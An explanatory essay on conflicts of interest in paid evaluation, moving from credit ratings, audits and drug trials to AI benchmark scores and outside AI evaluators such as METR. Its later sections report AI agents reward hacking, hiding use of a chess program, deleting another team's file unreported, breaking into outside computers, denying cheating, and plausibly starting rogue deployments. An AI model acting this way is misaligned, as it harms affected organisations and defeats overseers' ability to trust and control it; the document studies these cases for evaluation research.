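Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The rise saved the average borrower about $51,000 a year in interest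 at the time. Since both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in the economy can't explain why S&P caught up. S&P's ratings rose only for borrowers that probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

The higher ratings may also have been more accurate, however, because a borrower that pays an agency may show it confidential information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same two switches and finds that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely in predicting defaults once borrowers paid them. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. An AI tester that works closely with a developer may similarly produce a report that is both more favorable and better informed. A buyer can't tell which effect is larger just from knowing that the developer paid, so the buyer needs to know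 how accurate earlier reports of that kind were.

More recently, Strobl and Xia (2012) compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. They found that S&P was more likely to give the higher rating when its conflict of interest was especially severe, for example when a company had a lot of short-term debt or a new chief executive. Their abstract appears in Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, which lists five studies, all favorable to Egan-Jones. Because the company chose the studies, the list calls for the same caution as highlights chosen by a developer, though this doesn't make any of the studies wrong.

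S&P may also rate a company higher than Egan-Jones does because the two agencies honestly disagree. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* applies five sets of tests and concludes that rating inflation explains part of the difference. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones had rated lower than S&P did were riskier.

Payment by investors creates a different conflict. Investors who already own a company's bonds may not want them downgraded, and some want high ratings on riskier, higher-paying bonds so that they are allowed to buy them. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) reports that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, gave more optimistic and less accurate ratings to companies that more of its clients had invested in, and was slower to downgrade them. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found no general advantage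 for either way of paying. Of two agencies paid by borrowers, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

So a tester paid by buyers isn't necessarily neutral. A firm that has already put an agent into its accounts department may prefer a test that justifies the decision. The wholesaler, which hasn't bought an agent yet, would be a better client for a tester than a trade group whose members all use the same agent.

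### Two departments and a costly downgrade

Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of one credit rating agency. One assigned the initial ratings to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and dealt with the banks that created them, while the other monitored the CDOs afterwards. CDOs are pools of debt divided into slices, some of which are repaid before others, and their collapse was central to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Both departments used the same mathematical model but chose their own inputs, such as how likely the debts were to default together.

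For 355 CDOs, the researchers had figures from both departments within 180 days of each other. The monitoring department rated the underlying debts at least one notch lower in 37% of cases and at least one notch higher in only 10%. It put the overall risk about 5% higher. Later downgrades showed that its assumptions about defaults had been more accurate, even though people in the industry generally thought the rating department had more staff and better pay. Based on the monitoring department's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one top-rated slice that failed the agency's test for that rating. The agency doesn't seem to have acted on this.

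The monitoring department worked later, so newer information might explain the differences. This is less likely because Griffin and Tang found similar differences for pools that were already almost complete at the start, and for the years before the mortgage market collapsed. The comparison suggests asking a developer whether the people who produced the 98% figure also had to sell the agent, and whether anyone else in the company got a different number.

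Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, measured how much a downgrade would cost a rating agency's client by using loans whose interest rates rise after some downgrades but not others. Under a $2.25 billion loan that Disney took out in 2005, a fall from A+ to A cost nothing, while a further fall to A− could add $225,000 a year. If agencies cared only about credit risk, these contract terms shouldn't affect their rating decisions.

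When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, rating agencies were about 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in any quarter. The effect was strongest for clients that were potentially most profitable to the agency. The pattern also held after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when everyone could see that some borrowers were in trouble, which suggests that it wasn't just due to borrowers hiding bad news from the agencies.

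S&P and Moody's had paid large settlements to the US government over inflated ratings and had promised to protect the quality of their work. Herpfer and Maturana found no improvement afterwards, and the pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. The banks that made these loans seem to have allowed for this, charging higher interest where agencies had more reason to avoid a downgrade. Less informed investors who bought the loans later allowed for it less. This fits Cain's suggestion that people who regularly deal with conflicted advisers cope better with them.

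### What sponsorship does to drug studies

Companies that make drugs and medical devices pay for many of the studies that test them. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined the results of 75 papers that had compared these studies with ones the companies didn't pay for.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. If 60 in 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 76 in 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers allowed a comparison of harms, and their findings were too uncertain to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

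These ratios are much smaller than the one in the cancer drug study Goldman cites, where unfavorable conclusions were over seven times as common without company money. Unfavorable conclusions are rarer, so a ratio based on them would look larger even if sponsorship had the same effect. The cancer study also covered only one field, so the broader review is a better guide for a buyer to what sponsorship usually does.

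The reviewers found that sponsored and other studies did not differ in most of the standard signs of a badly run trial, such as faulty assignment of patients to groups or the loss of patients during the study. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Cochrane concludes that the standard checks miss some source of bias.

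A company can influence a trial's result before it starts by choosing a weak competing drug or a question on which its product is likely to do well. The review can't distinguish this from the other explanation raised by the cancer study, that companies sponsor products they already expect to do well. Either way, a tester that followed its own rules may still have tested an AI agent on tasks that suited the developer. A buyer should check the choice of tasks before giving weight to the procedure, and should read the results before the summary.

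### Reasons to let firms choose their auditors

Linda DeAngelo made the best-known argument for trusting auditors that clients choose in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). She defined audit quality as the chance that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it or, in terms of the earlier formula, neither misses a fault nor hides it. She argued that a large auditor has more to lose from hiding a fault, because its other clients may leave if the truth comes out.

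Suppose an auditor has 100 equally valuable clients and one threatens to leave unless it gets a clean report. If being caught giving a false report would drive away a fifth of the others, the auditor would be risking about 20 clients to keep one, so it does better by staying honest as long as the chance of exposure is above about 5%. An auditor with three clients would lose less than half a client on average, so the threat would work even if exposure were certain.

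DeAngelo's argument explains why many auditors resist pressure, and Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives better incentives in markets with a few large firms. They cite evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without regulation. Arthur Andersen was among the largest auditors in the world, and S&P and Moody's had built their reputations over decades. The argument is weaker still for specialist testers of advanced AI models, who have only a handful of possible clients and could lose a large part of their income if one left.

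A new auditor may also miss things that a longer-serving one would catch. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely during the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a company. But companies in trouble may change auditors more often, so inexperience may not be the whole cause. Duflo and colleagues suggest that when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, a regulator might assign it for longer than a year. A longer assignment would also make sense for a tester that has to learn how a complicated agent connects to a company's payment systems.

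Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, found that South Korean companies whose auditors the regulator had chosen relied less on accounting adjustments that managers can use to shift profits. This agrees with the Gujarat experiment, but the regulator mostly picked companies it already considered risky, and they may have behaved better because they knew they were under suspicion. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) studied a later Korean rule that made companies change audit firms after six years. They found no significant change in audit quality, although auditors worked longer hours and charged more. Companies still chose their next auditor under that rule, as factories did under Gujarat's old rotation rule.

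### Testing an agent is harder to repeat than sampling a drain

Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because dozens of certified audit firms could do roughly the same job. There are fewer qualified testers of AI agents, and their skills differ. An auditor can also sample wastewater without knowing much about the factory's design, while an AI tester often needs the developer's help to see reasoning records or unreleased versions. A tester chosen at random would still depend on the developer for that access.

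Plants knew when their auditors would visit, and Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could have run its filters harder that day. Similarly, a developer that recognizes a tester's account could give the tester a more careful version of the agent. A tester that uses an ordinary customer account avoids this problem but gives up the extra access.

The largest difference is that the engineers in Gujarat had an agreed measurement to repeat. Without it, the researchers couldn't have identified false reports or paid anyone for accuracy. If another tester tried the wholesaler's invoice agent and got 95% instead of 90%, that wouldn't show either tester was biased. The testers may have used different tasks, rules or versions of the agent, as the developer and the first tester may have. Even if these all matched, two honest tests of 200 invoices could easily differ by five percentage points by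 chance.

Parts of a test can still be repeated. If the tester keeps full records, an independent checker could regrade a random 40 of the 200 invoices without seeing the original grades. This would catch a tester that had excused failures, provided there was a written definition of failure. If the tester also saved the agent's exact version and the test setup, the checker could rerun some of the jobs. Neither check would reveal that the invoices were too easy. For that, somebody with no stake in the result would have to draw a new sample, preferably from the invoices the wholesaler receives.

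Paying AI testers for accuracy would be riskier than it was to pay auditors for it in Gujarat. An auditor there could reliably match the engineers' readings only by measuring the pollution. An AI tester paid to agree with a second tester could instead copy that tester's tasks and grading habits, and both would collect the bonus even if the tasks were faulty.

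## Developers' own test results compared with outside results

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The model also scored 70.3% on the same test. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both come from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that created the test, so a developer's bias can't explain the gap of about 30 points.

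A developer's score for an agent can differ from an outside tester's because they tested different versions, used different setups or tasks, allowed different numbers of attempts, or graded the results differently. A buyer who knows which of these caused the gap can often tell which score applies to its own case.

### What the model could remember

The two Astra scores differ because of the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the model, describes both setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same basic software and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features keep the model's private reasoning between requests and condense a long history.

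OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, after its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that staff read records of the model's attempts and found that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

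Comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% overstates the effect of the settings. The official setup scored 13.3% on the public games, so part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Who reported the adapted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
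| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | ARC Prize |

Strands Agents was promoting its own software for running agents, so its figure deserves more caution than ARC Prize's. All of these scores compare the number of moves a model needed with the number people needed, so a score of 70.3% doesn't mean that the model fails three games in ten. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize told OpenAI that it leaves out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI would rather use the settings its customers get. Both approaches are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels. The wholesaler should look for the score from the setup closest to the one it will use. If it buys a finished product from OpenAI, that is probably the setup with OpenAI's settings. If its accounting software connects to the model in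 a way that discards the reasoning after each step, the agent could perform much worse than advertised.

OpenAI chose which score to advertise. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published the 62.7% on the same day. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of effort, and each number is the best of six scores. The level of effort made little difference in the adapted setup, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but much more in the standard setup, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

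### OpenAI's o3 and the test it paid for

In an older dispute, several things changed between the developer's test and the outside one. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, ran the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released to the public. That version solved about 10%.

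Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful setup, given the model more computing time, or used a different set of problems, since the earlier set had 180 problems and the later one 290. ARC Prize, which had also tested o3 in December, said the public version was a different, smaller model tuned for use in products. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the published figures don't show how much each one contributed. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI had therefore published a number close to what customers would get, but most people remembered the higher one.

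OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, but Epoch held back a set. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems it could access, and later admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

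The funding doesn't seem to have made Epoch lenient in this case, since it published a score less than half of OpenAI's. OpenAI's access to the answers is more troubling. Even if nobody trained o3 on them, a developer that can see the questions learns what kind of mathematics to train its model on. Outsiders can check for this by comparing scores on problems the developer has seen with scores on ones it hasn't. A buyer of an invoice agent could likewise ask for results on invoices that arrived after the developer finished building the agent.

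Both o3 scores are now far out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

### The best of ten

A developer can also get a flattering score by running the same test several times and publishing the best result. Suppose an agent gets exactly 90% of invoices right in the long run, and the developer tests it on 200 invoices. Luck makes the result vary, with a standard deviation of

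√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

If the developer makes ten such runs, each on fresh invoices, the best result will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true rate. The developer can then announce about 93%, which is three points too high. The best of two runs is on average about one point too high, and the best of fifty about four and a half. Chance affects larger tests less, so with 2,000 invoices per run, the best of ten would be only about one point too high.

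An inspector who regraded the winning run would find every entry correct. To see that the result was inflated, the inspector would have to know about the other nine runs. Alternatively, the developer could run the chosen version again on new invoices, and the expected result would fall back to 90%.

Selection of this kind can't explain the 98% in the wholesaler's example. An agent that handles 90% of invoices correctly would score 98% or more on a 200-invoice test less than once in 100,000 runs. The wholesaler should suspect easier tasks or looser grading.

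### Twenty-seven versions of one model

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, rewarded this kind of selection. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to identify models that companies were testing privately. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. A company could test many versions and make only the best one public.

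The researchers estimated the benefit by simulating the scores of many versions of one model. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as roughly 100 points from ten versions in one place and roughly 50 points from 20 versions in another. Their tests on the real site are easier to interpret. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

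Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It also said that the simulated gains depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which it expected to disappear as new votes came in. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error.

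That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Selection exploits differences within the margin of error, and here one copy ranked four models above the other. Arena's argument about new votes is much better, because new votes correct the score, as the developer's extra run on new invoices does. But they do so only once enough have arrived, and by then a company may already have announced its rank. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

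The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies avoided the question of companies choosing their best score. He also thought the hidden scores would help the public see how well each company was building useful models. A buyer may want those scores for the same reason it would want the developer's full list of tests.

Arena also argued that a good ranking should help companies find their best model, and some of Meta's 27 versions may have been better than others. But a version chosen for winning votes isn't necessarily the one customers get. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Maverick rose to second place in April 2025, which confused users because they didn't find it that good. Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

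Singh and colleagues have a stake too. Several of them worked for Cohere, which enters models in the same ranking and believed that the site showed its models too rarely. They disclosed this and gave the site's organizers their recommendations before publishing. Arena also has a stake, because it depends on people trusting its ranking. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, regardless of which side is more honest, but the size of the effect remains in dispute.

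### When a wrong answer counts as right

Two testers can disagree about whether the same run succeeded. Testers at NIST checked how models had solved Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises. They found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution it found online in three cases, and o3 had done so in one. A tester who checked only the final answers would have counted all four as successes.

AI researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. An invoice agent could do it by marking every difficult bill as a duplicate, which would leave no unprocessed invoices and no payment errors.

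The intent of a test isn't always clear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and left a chess program within its reach. Astra used the program in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that told the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra didn't use the program in any of five further runs, and lost. An outsider could therefore report that the model always cheats or never does, depending on the wording they chose.

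OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra on a related behaviour was also 0%. The company had built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. The 0% figure doesn't contradict Hoang's 20 out of 20, because hacking the wrong computer and getting help at chess are different tasks. But a buyer who read only that figure might expect the agent never to take shortcuts.

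### Comparing rivals on the same tasks

OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but not whether to choose OpenAI or Google. A developer also has little reason to publish a safety test in which a rival's model does better. Outsiders can give every company's models the same tasks and publish all the results together.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, does this for 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

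| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer is a poor substitute for knowing the exact version. Small differences in the table mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to rank it reliably against models with similar results but narrow enough to separate it clearly from Grok 4.7.

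These rates depend on Gray Swan's scenarios and on whether it recognizes cheating. Efroni warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at this, and proposes building detectable loopholes into tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

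Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers testing, red-teaming and training to make models safer, and promises findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card".

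These interests could bias the tracker in either direction. Gray Swan may want to keep a high-scoring developer as a customer, but a low score gives a developer a new reason to buy its safety training. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more sets of tests with the chip maker Nvidia. So far that doesn't seem to have protected Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest in November.

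Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This also makes the test harder to check. As with the 200 invoices, a buyer could ask for a few sample runs and grade them itself. It could also ask which of the ranked companies had paid Gray Swan in the past year.

### Reasons to believe the developer

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows that developers can know things about their models that outsiders don't. After ARC Prize published GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, outsiders could easily have concluded that the model was bad at learning new games. OpenAI knew how it had trained the model to use its earlier reasoning, recognized that the test software was deleting that reasoning, and showed how much the deletion mattered. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but its explanation was specific enough for others to test, and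 ARC Prize's later results with Astra supported it.

Developers' greater exposure also makes them a good source on rare faults, if they report what they find. The law gives them some reason to do so. The US Federal Trade Commission can take action against deceptive advertising, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. This threat is most effective for precise statements, such as a promise to enter 98% of a defined set of invoices correctly. The wholesaler would have much more trouble bringing a claim over OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A cautious company may also respond to the threat by publishing less.

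Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad, and these admissions deserve extra weight because a company rarely makes them about a good product. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) describes a disclosure OpenAI made that September and a statement that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

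Some of the developers' admissions are better evidence of candour than others. Anthropic's praise for a competitor is fairly convincing, although each company knew that the other was testing its models and had some reason to be polite. OpenAI's 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence, because it appeared in an advertisement for that model's successor. A company can also admit to individual incidents while understating the overall risk, which is one reason METR, an independent evaluator, reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

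### Employees as separate witnesses

The employees who tested an AI agent may disagree with the developer's announcement about it. They have seen much of the same evidence as the company but have different things to lose. Their salaries and shares give them reasons to stay quiet about a fault, but their professional reputations or fear of contributing to an accident may give them a reason to speak up.

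On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

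The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Both sides also have an interest in being believed, because OpenAI has to defend its decision and reputation, and the researchers have to explain why they lost their jobs. The three colleagues who signed the letter may have shared their information and agreed on the wording, so it doesn't count as three independent reports. An outsider would learn more from the messages to METR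 and the policies OpenAI says the researchers broke than from judging anyone's character.

The dismissals can also make the remaining employees' silence less informative to a buyer. Suppose that if an agent had a serious hidden fault, there would be a 50% chance of some employee speaking out, and that nobody would raise a false alarm. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and would raise a buyer's belief that there is no such fault from 50% to 67%. If fear lowers the chance of anyone speaking out to 10%, the ratio falls to 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and the buyer's belief rises only to 53%.

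This happens even if OpenAI's account is correct, as long as employees believe talking to outsiders could get them fired. A developer that wants its employees' silence to reassure buyers therefore has to convince the employees that they can speak. It could start by publishing a list of subjects they may discuss with outside testers without asking permission.

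## Case reports from outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An outside evaluator who can read a developer's internal records and question its staff may learn much of what an employee knows, without depending on the company for a salary. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, has done this several times and has published many of the terms the companies set.

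METR studies sabotage, runaway agents and the speed of AI research, so its approval would give the wholesaler little evidence about whether an agent pays the right supplier. But METR's experience shows how needing the developer's permission to see the evidence, and in some cases to publish, affects the credibility of a tester's findings.

### One corrected answer

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) checked that argument rather than building a separate one. METR's staff read the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and samples of test data.

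METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not penalized the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning, which could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

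METR attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company. If so, Anthropic gave a wrong answer without meaning to mislead. An outsider with access only to the public model would hardly have known what to ask.

METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims on trust and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

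An evaluator's approval is weaker evidence when the developer can withhold records. Suppose an evaluator spots 90% of serious problems when it has the relevant records and never raises a false alarm. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If a developer with a serious problem would withhold those records 30% of the time, a bad model gets approval with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37, and the ratio drops to 2.7, even though the evaluator is just as skilled and honest.

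METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it listed three significant and nine minor problems with Anthropic's argument. That was down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing. METR understood informally that the review was to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions.

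### Agreeing with the answer but not the evidence

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published a much more critical review of a different report, in which Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought that the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But METR's own tests had since suggested that the model could not do such work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR therefore accepted the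 conclusion but called Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate.

A developer could truthfully advertise this as "METR agrees that the risk is very low", and a reader would take it as praise for the developer's analysis. The same could happen with the invoice agent if a tester found the developer's 98% came from a badly designed test but got 98% in its own test. The wholesaler could rely on the figure, but it should be more careful with the developer's next figure.

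Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR wrote an updated review and recommended that people read the original. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic said before anyone challenged it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate.

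### Four companies with a way out

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it.

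The companies could not veto the final report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its non-public information, without the public learning that it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR promised to mention this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that these redactions did not meet that threshold.

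METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the project and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

An editor with no relationship to protect might well cut a weak and irrelevant claim. But an evaluator may demand stronger proof for claims that would annoy its host than for claims that would please it, which is how moral seduction would begin. An evaluator that avoids comparisons also gives customers less help in choosing between suppliers. Gray Swan, which tests agents with less help from their developers, names the worst performers.

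Silent exit weakens a favorable report less than it may seem to. Suppose an evaluator misses a serious problem 20% of the time, never raises a false alarm and always reports what it finds. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.20 = 5. If every company facing a bad report leaves, published approvals still have a ratio of 5, because the exits remove bad reports without adding good ones. But readers never see the bad reports, and they can't treat a missing report as a bad sign if they don't know the company took part.

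The greater danger is that the evaluator softens its findings so that nobody leaves. If it turned half of its unfavorable reports into favorable ones, a bad company would get approval with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60, and the ratio would fall to 1.7. Nothing in METR's account suggests softening on that scale, and METR stands by its conclusions. But readers have to rely on METR's own account to judge how much it softened its findings.

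### What the records revealed

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated how they had reasoned and worked together. It published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident*.

Outsiders with access only to the finished model could hardly have studied this, because no one can tell from its test scores how earlier versions reasoned or cooperated during development.

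*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, uses this incident to argue that evaluators need to work inside companies, because tests of the final version before release came too late to catch it. Apollo adds that some risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo would benefit if companies agreed, since it wants to be one of these evaluators, but the incident supports its point about timing.

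Preparing records for an outsider can also expose mistakes before the outsider reads them. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while preparing material for METR, staff later found transcripts the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

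Anthropic's first disclosure had therefore been incomplete, even though the company had looked for incidents and had every record it needed. A developer has a reason to check its records more carefully if it knows an outsider will ask for them. Similarly, auditors in Gujarat seemed to become more accurate after engineers had visited one of their clients.

### Evaluators with company laptops

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company gave the team equipment and workspace.

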